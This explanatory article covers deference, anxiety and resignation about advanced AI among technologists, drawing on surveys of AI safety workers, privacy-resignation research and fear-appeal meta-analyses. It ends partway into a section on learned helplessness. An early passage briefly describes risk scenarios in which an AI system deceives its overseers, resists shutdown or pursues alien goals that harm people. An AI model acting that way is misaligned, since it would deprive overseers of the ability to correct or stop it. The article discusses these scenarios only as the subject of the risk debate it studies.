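# Deference, Anxiety and Resignation about Advanced AI among Technologists

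## What do deference, anxiety and resignation about AI mean?

Deference, anxiety and resignation are three responses to the prospect of very powerful artificial intelligence (AI). They are most puzzling among technologists, the people who build, study or fund AI for a living, because some of them expect their field to transform or destroy the world. A few campaign or change what they work on. Others leave the question to colleagues they regard as cleverer (deference), worry for years without acting (anxiety), or decide that nothing they could do would make a difference (resignation).

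*Transformative AI* is AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies trying to build it. They train large general-purpose models, sell access to them, and employ many of the people who worry about how the models will develop. *Existential risk* is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes routes to catastrophe that include people using AI to design biological weapons, a system that deceives its overseers and resists shutdown, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* explains the fear behind this work, which is that a very capable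 system with alien goals might kill people because they are in its way, or as a side effect of pursuing those goals, the way builders pave over an anthill. Insiders call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

*AI safety* is a looser term. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the obvious definition, any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, doesn't match how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. The *AI safety community* is the network of researchers, organisations, funders and forums concerned specifically with catastrophic risk. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trace its ideas to the study of existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time) and longtermism (the view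 that the far future matters a great deal morally). They say the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. It also depends on a few donors. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

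The worry started small and mostly online. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings with drawing them into the field. Grace recalls in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* that in 2009 there were about twenty worried people in the South Bay, near San Francisco, and many more who commented on the relevant blogs. One professor told Transformer that most academics thought the subject "very fringe". DeepMind started in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and some of the blсog readers who cared about alignment got jobs there. By 2023 the heads of all three had signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025). In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic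 with a post that accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" and drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

### Belief, feeling and behaviour

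*Deference* means adopting a belief or decision because others have, without working it out oneself. Nobody can avoid it entirely, and a biologist who defers to engineers about a bridge is doing nothing wrong.

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, defines AI anxiety broadly as fear and stress from not understanding or controlling AI well enough. The review separates five kinds: fear of failing to keep up, fear of losing one's job or role, distrust of systems that watch and judge people, unease about machines that seem human, and dread of catastrophe. Jo does not treat AI anxiety as a diagnosis, and asks clinicians to judge whether a patient's fear is out of proportion to the threat. A clinician can probably do that for a patient who fears losing a particular job, but it is much harder with dread of extinction because experts dispute the size of the threat.

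*Resignation* means no longer trying to influence an outcome one cares about because one believes effort is useless. A programmer who never cared about AI risk is not resigned to it, and neither is Coxon, who left a job and raised an alarm. *Escapism* means turning to activities or hopes that relieve distress about a problem without affecting the problem, such as long evenings of video games or a vague faith that a benevolent machine will solve everything.

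People's beliefs about AI may not match their feelings or behaviour. Imagine a researcher, Ilse, who tests language models at an AI company. She might put the chance of catastrophe at 30%, yet feel little about it and keep working as usual. She might instead put it below 1% but lie awake worrying because she read a vivid story on a forum late at night. Or she might think catastrophe unlikely, feel no dread, and leave to open a bakery because research bored her. A friend who knew only that she had left might well assume, wrongly, that she was resigned about AI.

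Her 30% estimate could come from a year of reading or from something her team leader said at lunch, and the number would be the same either way. So asking technologists for their p(doom) reveals what they believe, but little about how anxious they are, how they spend their days, or whether they reached the estimate themselves.

### The proposed chain of causes

One plausible explanation links these responses in a sequence of separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A person believes in a threat that seems beyond control, the person's group rewards some reactions and frowns on others, and the person then defers, withdraws or looks for relief.

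Showing that technologists believe in the threat requires questioning a sample that isn't mainly people eager to talk about it, and separating the estimates people worked out themselves from those they repeated. Studying control requires measuring both how much influence people think they have and how much they actually have, because otherwise nobody can tell a mistaken sense of helplessness from a realistic one. A claim about the group's influence requires showing that people are treated differently for their reactions or answer differently around colleagues. For example, two researchers might react differently to the same evidence and only one might get a grant, or a researcher might give a lower p(doom) in private than in front of colleagues.

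The relevant evidence for the final step is how people act over time, such as whether those who felt powerless in January did less by December than those who didn't.

Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which AI-related stress was correlated with anxiety and accounted for about 12% of the variation in it. The technology may have made people anxious, or anxious people may find any new technology stressful. Jo warns against a causal reading, partly because the study looked at a single moment and partly because its questionnaire covered stress from technology in general.

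The chain could also run backwards. Exhaustion may lead an engineer to believe that nothing works, because that belief makes it easier to rest. Anxious people may also seek out the AI safety community, in which case a high level of worry there would reflect who joined, whatever effect the community then had on them. Even if every step holds for some people, others may stop partway, since psychologists have long found that fear moves some people to act and paralyses others.

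### Digital resignation

Resignation need not reflect a lack of courage or poor reasoning, and the best-developed model of why comes from research on privacy.

*The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. The researchers doubted marketers' claim that people knowingly trade their data for discounts. In the survey, 84% agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% agreed that they had come to accept that they had little control over it. The researchers counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. People who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned.

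Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, turned the idea into a theory of *digital resignation*, the condition of people who want to control the information that digital companies hold about them but feel unable to. Draper and Turow call it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. On this account, a person may give up on privacy because she correctly sees that she lacks control.

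That "correctly" is an argument, though, because none of these surveys measured how much control people really had. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, put similar questions to 2,014 adults, mostly online, and found that 74% were resigned. They also gave respondents a true-or-false test of 17 statements about privacy practice and law. They found that 57% of respondents were resigned and also failed the test. That is roughly three-quarters of the resigned, the same failure rate as in the whole sample. So most resigned Americans did not become resigned through expert knowledge. They may still be right, since a person can know little about federal law and still notice that advertisements keep following her around.

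Resignation has an even weaker connection with behaviour. In the 2015 survey, 43% of people said they would let their supermarket record all their purchases in return for discounts, and 57% of those people were resigned, compared with 58% of all respondents. The statistical relationship between resignation and taking such deals was −0.01, effectively zero. The two survey statements measure a wish and a belief, but not whether anyone stopped trying. A German study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, distinguished between these. Users felt powerless and distrustful, but the sense that protecting oneself is futile was the least common part of their cynicism.

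In the 2023 survey, 79 per cent of respondents said it was urgent for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information. Many people had evidently given up on protecting their own data but still wanted Congress to protect it. An engineer at an AI company could be in the same position. She may be right that refusing one task would change nothing, since a colleague would do it, but wrong to infer that a law, or a refusal by fifty colleagues, would change nothing either.

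Technologists also differ from shoppers, and from each other, in how much power they have. Hubinger runs a team inside a leading company, while a programmer at an insurance firm has little more say over AI than any other voter. If both said they had no influence over AI, the programmer could be roughly right and Hubinger badly mistaken.

Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025), in *Data disaffection*, place the cause further outside the individual, in structures that encourage people to accept data collection as inevitable. The equivalent for AI is the inevitability belief, the idea that someone will build the technology whatever any person, company or state does. This belief would suit the companies building AI very well, but it could still be true.

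### Explaining a belief does not refute it

A psychologist might show that Ilse believes in catastrophe because she is anxious by temperament, her friends all believe it, and it makes her job feel important. Even then, AI could still be on course to kill everyone. The outcome depends on how the systems work and what people do with them, and Ilse's temperament isn't evidence about either. Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy.

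Explaining how Ilse came to her opinion can lower its value as evidence. If she would have believed in catastrophe whatever the facts were, her belief carries no information about them, and anyone who had deferred to her should go back to the arguments. Discounting her opinion removes a reason for worry without providing a reason for confidence.

People use such accounts against both the worried and the unworried. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who warn that a tight-knit community of people concerned about AI may be prone to motivated reasoning and groupthink. A cruder version is that the worry is all marketing. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's statement that way because Anthropic was weeks from a stock-market listing. But by Grace's dates, people were losing sleep or changing careers over AI before any of today's prominent AI companies existed, so chief executives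 did not invent the worry. Some executives may still find it useful now.

*AI Risk Denialism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) likens scepticism about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for its root causes, and suggests ways to reduce it. Critics of the AI industry have also been accused of being in denial, in their case about how far AI will reach into everyday life. Bender (2026) objects in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* that this label portrays critics as afraid, under-informed or wishful, when they have considered the boosters' premises and rejected them. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* assigns every camp a stage of grief, but cautions that this is "not a psychological diagnosis". Because the scheme can fit every position, it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

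The arguments people give in public are mostly about AI itself. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series, into their premises. It found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, and the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The paper makes no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Fear or pride may lie behind any of these arguments, but finding such a motive would not show how fast capabilities will arrive.

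## How common are anxiety and hopelessness among people who work on AI?

Nobody has asked a representative sample of technologists how anxious or hopeless they feel about AI. The most detailed figures come from a 2026 survey by Spencer Greenberg, who founded ClearerThinking.org, a website of psychological tools. His respondents were a small, self-selected group.

### Greenberg's survey

Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare or the growth of the effective altruism movement. Greenberg presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people quit partway. Rodriguez (2026), in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world*, puts the sample at about 80. The typical respondent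 was between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

The team gave respondents a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they faced in their work. The median respondent picked six. Difficulty switching off was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety or worry at 54%. Fewer people picked loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), trouble in relationships (28%) or fear of their own or other people's death (22%). Just over half (52%) thought these difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

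Yet very few respondents appeared to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depression. Most were functioning, but under strain. One said that the world's need is effectively unlimited, so "no amount of work registers as enough". Another alternated between working frantically and procrastinating while burnt out.

The 29% figure for hopelessness is hard to use. Greenberg's team combined hopelessness and depression in one answer option because the two tend to go together, so a researcher who felt sure that AI would kill everyone and one who was depressed after a failed grant application could both have chosen it. Depending on how many people answered, 29% represents between 17 and 32 people. Even in a random sample of 80, chance alone could shift the figure by ten points either way.

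The sample wasn't random, and it had two opposing biases. A questionnaire about psychological difficulties probably attracts people who have them. But this one went to people currently working in the field, so it would miss those who best fit the definition of resignation, the people who had decided that effort was useless and left.

Greenberg's team also asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health, on a scale that started at "not at all." A couple of respondents objected that they could not say on this scale that the work had helped. They had felt hopeless before, and having something to do had largely cured it. Others remembered their anxiety falling once they began. These accounts may well be accurate, but people whose anxiety rose had more reason to leave the work and so were less likely to respond.

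### The risk or the job?

The survey offers only weak evidence that thinking about extinction makes people miserable. Few respondents chose fear of death, and only about 9% mentioned it when they described their difficulties in their own words. Trouble switching off, imposter syndrome and burnout are also familiar to people who work in law firms and laboratories. Some respondents work on factory farming, which is not an extinction risk, and 80,000 Hours reports only combined percentages for all respondents.

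In the online discussion that followed, one reader compared the figures with those for early-career academics, found with a chatbot's help. The academic figures came from the journal Nature's surveys of 6,320 PhD students and 7,600 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD), a meta-analysis of studies of PhD students, and small studies in Australia and Berlin.

| Difficulty | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
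|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students often had imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of Berlin doctoral researchers were severely lonely during the COVID-19 pandemic |
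| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

The reader suggested that AI safety may have recreated the long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers found in other workplaces. It is also more flattering for people in the field to blame their distress on the importance of their work than on these conditions.

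This is a reasonable suspicion, but the table can't confirm it, because hardly any row compares like with like. For anxiety, the 54% counts people who ticked "worry", which is a much lower bar than the clinically significant symptoms counted in the 17%. Very few of Greenberg's respondents appeared to have a clinical disorder, so by that standard they might even be doing better than PhD students.

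Someone else replied that academia is a poor benchmark, since academics' mental health is notoriously bad because of low pay, too many PhDs for the available posts, and no job security. AI safety is comparatively well funded. If its workers are just as distressed without those pressures, facing the prospect of catastrophe every day must itself add to their distress.

Many AI safety jobs are insecure, which weakens that argument. Organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff, according to a 2025 estimate that is probably too low. Training programme organisers expected to offer between 2,000 and 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them lasting only a few months. A staff count isn't directly comparable with a yearly number of fellowships, but temporary places are clearly a large part of the field. Of 647 people who had completed one of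 nine fellowships, 21.5% had also done another. MATS, a prominent research fellowship, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has since accepted between 4% and 7%. It once followed up 18 fellows five months after their extended funding ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed.

Some of these fellowships pay well, unlike most postdocs. But a postdoc usually has funding for a year or more, while an AI safety fellow may have to apply for the next few months' income almost as soon as the last application succeeds. So similar levels of distress in the two fields wouldn't show whether the prospect of extinction is an extra burden.

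The best evidence that anxiety and hopelessness are common among people who work on AI comes from a psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety and has described several typical clients, with details changed to hide their identities. An engineer at a company that fights ageing concludes that AI will soon either destroy humanity or cure ageing anyway, quits, and wonders whether there is any point in flossing. An anxious woman can't find out whether she has one year left or five, and feels worse when her own therapist treats the fear as irrational. A researcher who lives far from the main AI safety hubs checks social media constantly and has nobody nearby who understands. An undergraduate works until he burns out, then becomes depressed because he can't work. A graduate is rejected from every job he or she applies for in the field and settles for something unrelated.

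Overwork and rejection hurt people in any competitive profession. The engineer's trouble is different because it depends on a belief about AI, and a permanent contract wouldn't have fixed it. But a therapist meets only people who seek help, and these portraits don't include how many clients fit each one.

Believing that their work reduces the risk of extinction may also make ordinary strain worse for people in AI safety. A senior programme manager in the field suspects that they burn out even when their hours aren't especially long, because they always have a reason to keep working. That would fit the high figures for guilt and for trouble switching off. This explanation is probably closer to the truth than blaming only the risk or only the job, but nobody has tested it.

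Testing whether beliefs about AI risk or insecure jobs contribute to anxiety would take a much larger sample and a comparison group. Researchers could survey several thousand people, some in AI safety and some in equally competitive fields where catastrophe is not a concern. They could then compare people on similar contracts who disagree about the danger. If those who put the chance of catastrophe at 40% slept worse than those who put it at 1%, the belief might be a cause, though an anxious temperament could also produce both the belief and the bad sleep. If people on three-month grants slept worse than permanent staff who gave the same estimate, insecure contracts might be a cause too. Greenberg's sample of about 80 volunteers is too small to divide this way and has no comparison group.

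### Stress at the AI companies and the UK's testing institute

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported on stress at the leading AI companies and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests powerful AI models. According to SBS's *AI 기업, 우리 목숨 걸고 도박"…안전 우려에 떠나는 연구원들*, a South Korean account of the article, several AISI employees had taken sick leave because of stress and were getting counselling. The newspaper's sources attributed the stress to a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and to worry about how fast the technology was spreading and improving. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian account, mentions four further sources who described how the testing deadlines affected staff.

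A Google DeepMind employee told the newspaper that making AI safer felt like an impossible mission. The employee added that many people were confused and were quitting or taking sick leave for their mental health. This came partly from a sense of losing control and partly from a sense of building something harmful. The employee gave the example of a dispute in April, when Google staff objected to the use of AI models in classified US military work. Others in the industry worried about AI in power grids and war zones. A former AISI researcher described constantly worrying about whether anything could stop what was happening, and thought that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially alarmed by recent models.

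Fear of extinction is only part of the distress that the newspaper's sources described. Some were upset about what their employers' customers might do with today's systems, and some had too many tests to run. According to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a Russian account of the same article, a former AISI employee thought that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to very stressful and sometimes toxic management. If so, the belief can harm people who don't share it, such as an engineer who thinks extinction very unlikely but whose manager treats every deadline as a matter of human survival.

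None of this shows how common such distress is. We can't tell whether "several" people on sick leave is an alarming share of the staff or normal for an office with hard deadlines without knowing the number of employees and the usual rate of sick leave. People who have experienced stress are also likely to talk to journalists about it more often than people who haven't.

The newspaper counted more than a dozen senior researchers who had quit OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind in the previous two years while voicing concerns about safety. SBS names three people who left in 2026. Hieu Pham, who left OpenAI and went home to Vietnam, described declining mental health as real, miserable and frightening. Mrinank Sharma left safety research at Anthropic to study poetry, and wrote a letter warning that the world was in danger and that acting on one's values was hard. Coxon posted an accusation against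 the companies. Only Pham's statement is plainly a report of distress, so a departure over safety is not necessarily a sign of a breakdown.

People can also find AI work very stressful without any fear of extinction. Felix Hill, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote a personal essay, *200Bn Weights of Responsibility* (Hill, 2024), about how the boom that followed ChatGPT affected researchers' lives. At a friend's fortieth birthday party, a small queue of guests formed to ask him about AI, the one subject he was trying not to think about. He had given up watching the news, but the adverts during football matches were also about AI.

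Most of the pressures Hill lists come from money and competition. A small improvement to a language model could now move a company's share price by billions of dollars, and researchers' training had not prepared them for this. Rivalry between a few large companies made research feel like a war. Sudden wealth also caused anxiety. The largest models cost so much to train that a scientist with a good idea often couldn't test it, and employers who feared helping competitors had become less willing to let people publish. High turnover broke up teams that had protected their members, and former allies went to work for competitors.

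When his mother died in April 2023, Hill was in a psychiatric hospital with acute psychosis, and he thought stress was probably an important factor in his illness. Long periods of severe anxiety and depression followed. He wrote the essay after he had begun to feel better, and he praised his employer's support. The stresses he describes don't include extinction. He still thought AI research was a wonderful profession that might help to answer some of the great questions of science. One man's essay can't establish what is typical, but it illustrates why distress at an AI company isn't, by itself, evidence of fear about AI's future.

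### What most AI researchers worry about

Greenberg's respondents had mostly chosen their careers because they thought the problems were enormous. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a much wider group by researchers at University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and 4,260 people gave usable answers. About 77% of them worked in universities or research organisations.

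The team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% the effect on jobs. Fewer named existential risk (3.4%) than hype (5.1%), bias (4.5%) or privacy (4.0%). Another 1.4% said that nothing worried them. In response to a separate question, 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

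O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on long-term and speculative dangers. It is good evidence that extinction isn't the main concern of most people who publish AI research, but much weaker evidence that they think the danger is negligible. A researcher asked for their biggest worry might put the chance of human extinction at 5% and still write "misinformation" because it was in the news that morning.

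The way the team sorted the answers also kept the figure low. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes reading and labelling thousands of them by hand, and warns that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. The team labelled those answers separately, as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to the 3% for existential risk gives 12%, or less if some answers had two of these labels. That total includes people who were thinking about ordinary failures of control. It leaves out "malicious use", which may include some people who had engineered pandemics in mind. Karanam notes that few people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so the number is unknown.

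Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) was inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. The share who named existential risk was about the same in industry and in universities. But the survey covered everyone from computer vision specialists to social scientists who study AI, so it can't show how people felt inside the few companies that build the most powerful systems. It's also more than two years old. The researchers answered before the recent models that alarmed specialists at AISI, and well before Coxon quit, so the figure might be higher now.

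The UCL team asked people what worried them but not how severe the worry was, so their survey doesn't show how many AI researchers are anxious. Greenberg's survey doesn't show how many of the anxious ones are anxious about extinction. Intense dread of extinction is probably concentrated among people who work on the risk or whose social life centers on it, and uncommon in the wider profession, but this is an inference from two surveys that put different questions to different groups.

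### Support programmes

Respondents to Greenberg's survey who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to name them among the things that had helped most. But cognitive behavioural therapy often asks patients to weigh the evidence for a fear, and Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that this doesn't help someone who has already spent a long time on the evidence and found it frightening. He recommends that people accept that catastrophe is possible while continuing to work to prevent it.

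The best-documented programme for this group is the CBT Lab, which Rethink Wellbeing designed for people who work on effective altruism's causes. Groups of five or six meet online for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, and participants complete a workbook between meetings. A trained volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist supervises the volunteers. The programme takes about five hours a week, and participants pay what they can afford, including nothing.

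Rethink Wellbeing advertises that its course adds about six productive hours a week, based on what participants reported in 2025. Estimates from earlier rounds were eight and nine hours. If six is right, participants would make up the forty hours that the course takes in about seven weeks. But these are participants' own estimates of their productivity, collected by the organisation that runs the course. People tend to sign up for help when things are going badly, and many would have felt better three months later without any course. Participants also have a motive to believe that the forty hours they put in were worthwhile.

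A planned study is unlikely to settle the matter. Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program* registers a comparison of four versions of the programme, with about 150 participants. One version uses pairs instead of groups, one has fewer meetings, and one replaces CBT with Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which people talk to different "parts" of themselves. Participants choose their own version and assess their own progress. Everyone gets some form of the programme, so if all four groups improved, it could be because every version works or because people recover with time. The registration lists the study as not yet enrolling. More than 350 people applied for the programme in 2023, far more than could take part, so a lottery for places would have provided a fair comparison group with very little extra effort.

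## When does fear move people to act, and when does it paralyse them?

Frightened people are most likely to act when they believe they can do something that would work. Psychologists have been testing this idea since the 1950s, mostly with warnings about smoking, cancer, driving and other dangers that people can reduce by changing their own habits. They agree much less about how fear affects people who see no remedy. Some expect such people to deny or avoid the problem, but the largest review of the experiments found that a frightening message usually still helped a little. Technologists who fear AI are often in this position, because nobody has shown which actions would prevent a catastrophe.

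### Controlling the danger or the fear

The best-known account is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It extends a 1970 theory by the psychologist Howard Leventhal, who thought that people facing a threat try to reduce the danger and, separately, to manage their own fear. Witte tried to explain when one effort displaces the other.

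In Witte's model, someone who reads a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, the person feels little fear and considers the warning no further. If it seems serious, the person goes on to judge *efficacy*, which has two parts. *Response efficacy* is the belief that a remedy works, for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus. *Self-efficacy* is the belief that one can carry it out, for example that one could sit through the injection.

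Frightened people who believe that a protective action works, and that they can take it, try to control the danger, for example by getting an injection. People who lack either belief try to control their fear instead. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who decide that they can text safely, which makes them feel better but leaves them in as much danger as before.

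Suppose Marek, an engineer who maintains an AI company's training software, reads Jacob Coxon's post accusing the companies of gambling with people's lives. He may think Coxon is exaggerating and get on with his day. If he takes the post seriously, he looks for something to do and considers moving to the company's alignment team. He asks for a transfer if he believes that alignment research lowers the risk and that he could learn to do it. If he thinks the research is hopeless, or that the team would never take him, he is still afraid, but he can reduce the fear by muting the word "extinction" on social media, deciding that people like Coxon are always wrong, or telling himself that somebody else would do his job anyway.

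Marek might dismiss the warning because it frightens him or because he has studied the arguments and found them weak. His colleagues would struggle to tell which, because he could say the same thing at lunch in either case. Witte's model describes one way that people come to deny a threat, but it can't be used to identify which sceptics are in denial.

The model also fits AI less well than it fits tetanus, because a health campaign recommends an action that researchers have already tested. When Marek doubts that alignment research will work, he may be reading the evidence correctly, and a campaigner who raised his confidence by overstating what the research can do would mislead him.

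### What the experiments found

According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours scare tactics, but the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American charity, considers them ineffective. Both organisations can cite research that supports their position.

In a typical experiment, researchers show some people a frightening message and others a milder one or none, then compare the two groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Reviewers who pool such experiments report the difference in standard deviations, written as *d*. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

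Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, concluded that strong fear changes behaviour most when the message also conveys high efficacy (that the recommended action works and that people are capable of it), and produces the most defensive reactions when the message conveys low efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, converted Witte and Allen's results to standardised effect sizes (*d*). Statements that the recommended action works were associated with stronger intentions (0.34, from 24 comparisons) and more of the recommended behaviour (0.26, from 12). Statements that people are capable of the action had associations of about the same size.

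Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, applied much stricter criteria, including only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. One of the three researchers later wrote on the website Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviewers had not selected studies rigorously enough. In these experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31), and greater efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (0.71). Peters and colleagues advised campaigners to use threats only after a pilot study had shown that the campaign raised efficacy.

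In the largest review, *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues pooled 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total, and found an average effect of 0.29. With an effect of that size, the average person who saw the frightening message would be ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that mentioned efficacy did better than messages that didn't, but both kinds worked. Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested and rejected the idea that fear backfires without efficacy, and found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired on average.

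| Review | Evidence | Fear with efficacy | Fear without efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Experiments on attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Most behaviour change | Most defensive reactions |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments on behaviour | 0.31 | No effect |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.35 if the message said the action works | 0.18 if it didn't address whether the action works |

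The reviewers agree that efficacy helps, but disagree about whether fear without it does harm, nothing or a little good. They probably disagree partly because they defined "without efficacy" differently. A message that doesn't mention a remedy may still reach people who know one. A smoker who reads about lung cancer, for example, already knows that quitting would help. Many of the 154 samples in which Tannenbaum and colleagues found no efficacy statement may therefore have included people with a strong sense of efficacy.

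Bigsby and Albarracín dealt with this by separately counting messages that cast doubt on the remedy, such as warnings that people can catch HIV even when they use a condom. The average effect of these messages was still positive, at 0.23. For messages stressing that the action was difficult, the effect fell to 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither kind of message backfired on average, though the two figures come from only 17 and 10 comparisons.

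The reviewers also measured different things. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, while Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged it with attitudes and intentions. Intending to exercise is much easier than doing it, so fear without efficacy might change what people say without changing their habits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Tannenbaum and colleagues got consistent results when they analysed behaviour separately.

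An average can also hide cases in which fear backfired. Tannenbaum and colleagues list an experiment about getting help for bulimia in which the frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when it conveyed low efficacy and 1.40 when it conveyed high efficacy. Each figure comes from only 22 people. A much larger experiment found almost no effect at low efficacy (−0.01, 277 people) and a large one at high efficacy (0.81, 278 people). Yet in an experiment on exercise, the frightening message had the largest effect (1.42) when it left out efficacy and no benefit (−0.11) when its only statement about efficacy was that people were capable of exercising. Each of those two figures comes from 40 people, so some of the difference is surely chance.

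That exercise experiment was also the only one Bigsby and Albarracín found that varied the two parts of efficacy independently. Across all their comparisons, telling people that the remedy works made fear more effective, but telling them they were capable of it made no difference. If the same were true of AI, Marek's company would get more transfers by showing its engineers that alignment research had reduced some danger than by assuring them they were clever enough to do it. I would not give this result much weight, since two-thirds of the messages didn't mention people's capability.

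On this evidence, paralysis is a possible reaction to fear without a remedy, but not the usual one. Several details suggest that warnings about AI would have weaker effects than these averages:

- **Repeated effort.** Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.43 when the message asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, and 0.21 when it asked for a repeated one, such as regular exercise. Signing an open letter is a single action, but retraining as an alignment researcher takes years.
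- **Shared dangers.** Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer and only 0.06 for messages about the environment, where one person's behaviour hardly changes the outcome. Tannenbaum and colleagues put environmental and social topics at 0.24, however, with no clear difference from other subjects.
- **Pride.** Some messages mentioned death and also asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a tan. The average effect was −0.11, with a margin of error wide enough to include a modest effect in either direction. An engineer who is proud of building AI is in a similar position when someone asks him to stop.
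- **Familiar warnings.** More fear doesn't always add anything. Across 21 samples, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, people who read a more threatening article about the virus felt only slightly more threatened than people who read a milder one, and their intentions were no stronger. Technologists who have already read dozens of warnings about AI may react in the same way to the next one.

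Only 71 of the 248 samples in the largest review included a measure of how afraid people felt. The experiments therefore show the effects of frightening messages, usually within a day, but provide little evidence about people who have been afraid for years.

### Learned helplessness

Research on prolonged distress began with an accidental finding, which Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recall in *From helplessness to controllability*. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone, and later put them in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping over a low hurdle. Most of these dogs never learned to escape, though other dogs learned easily.

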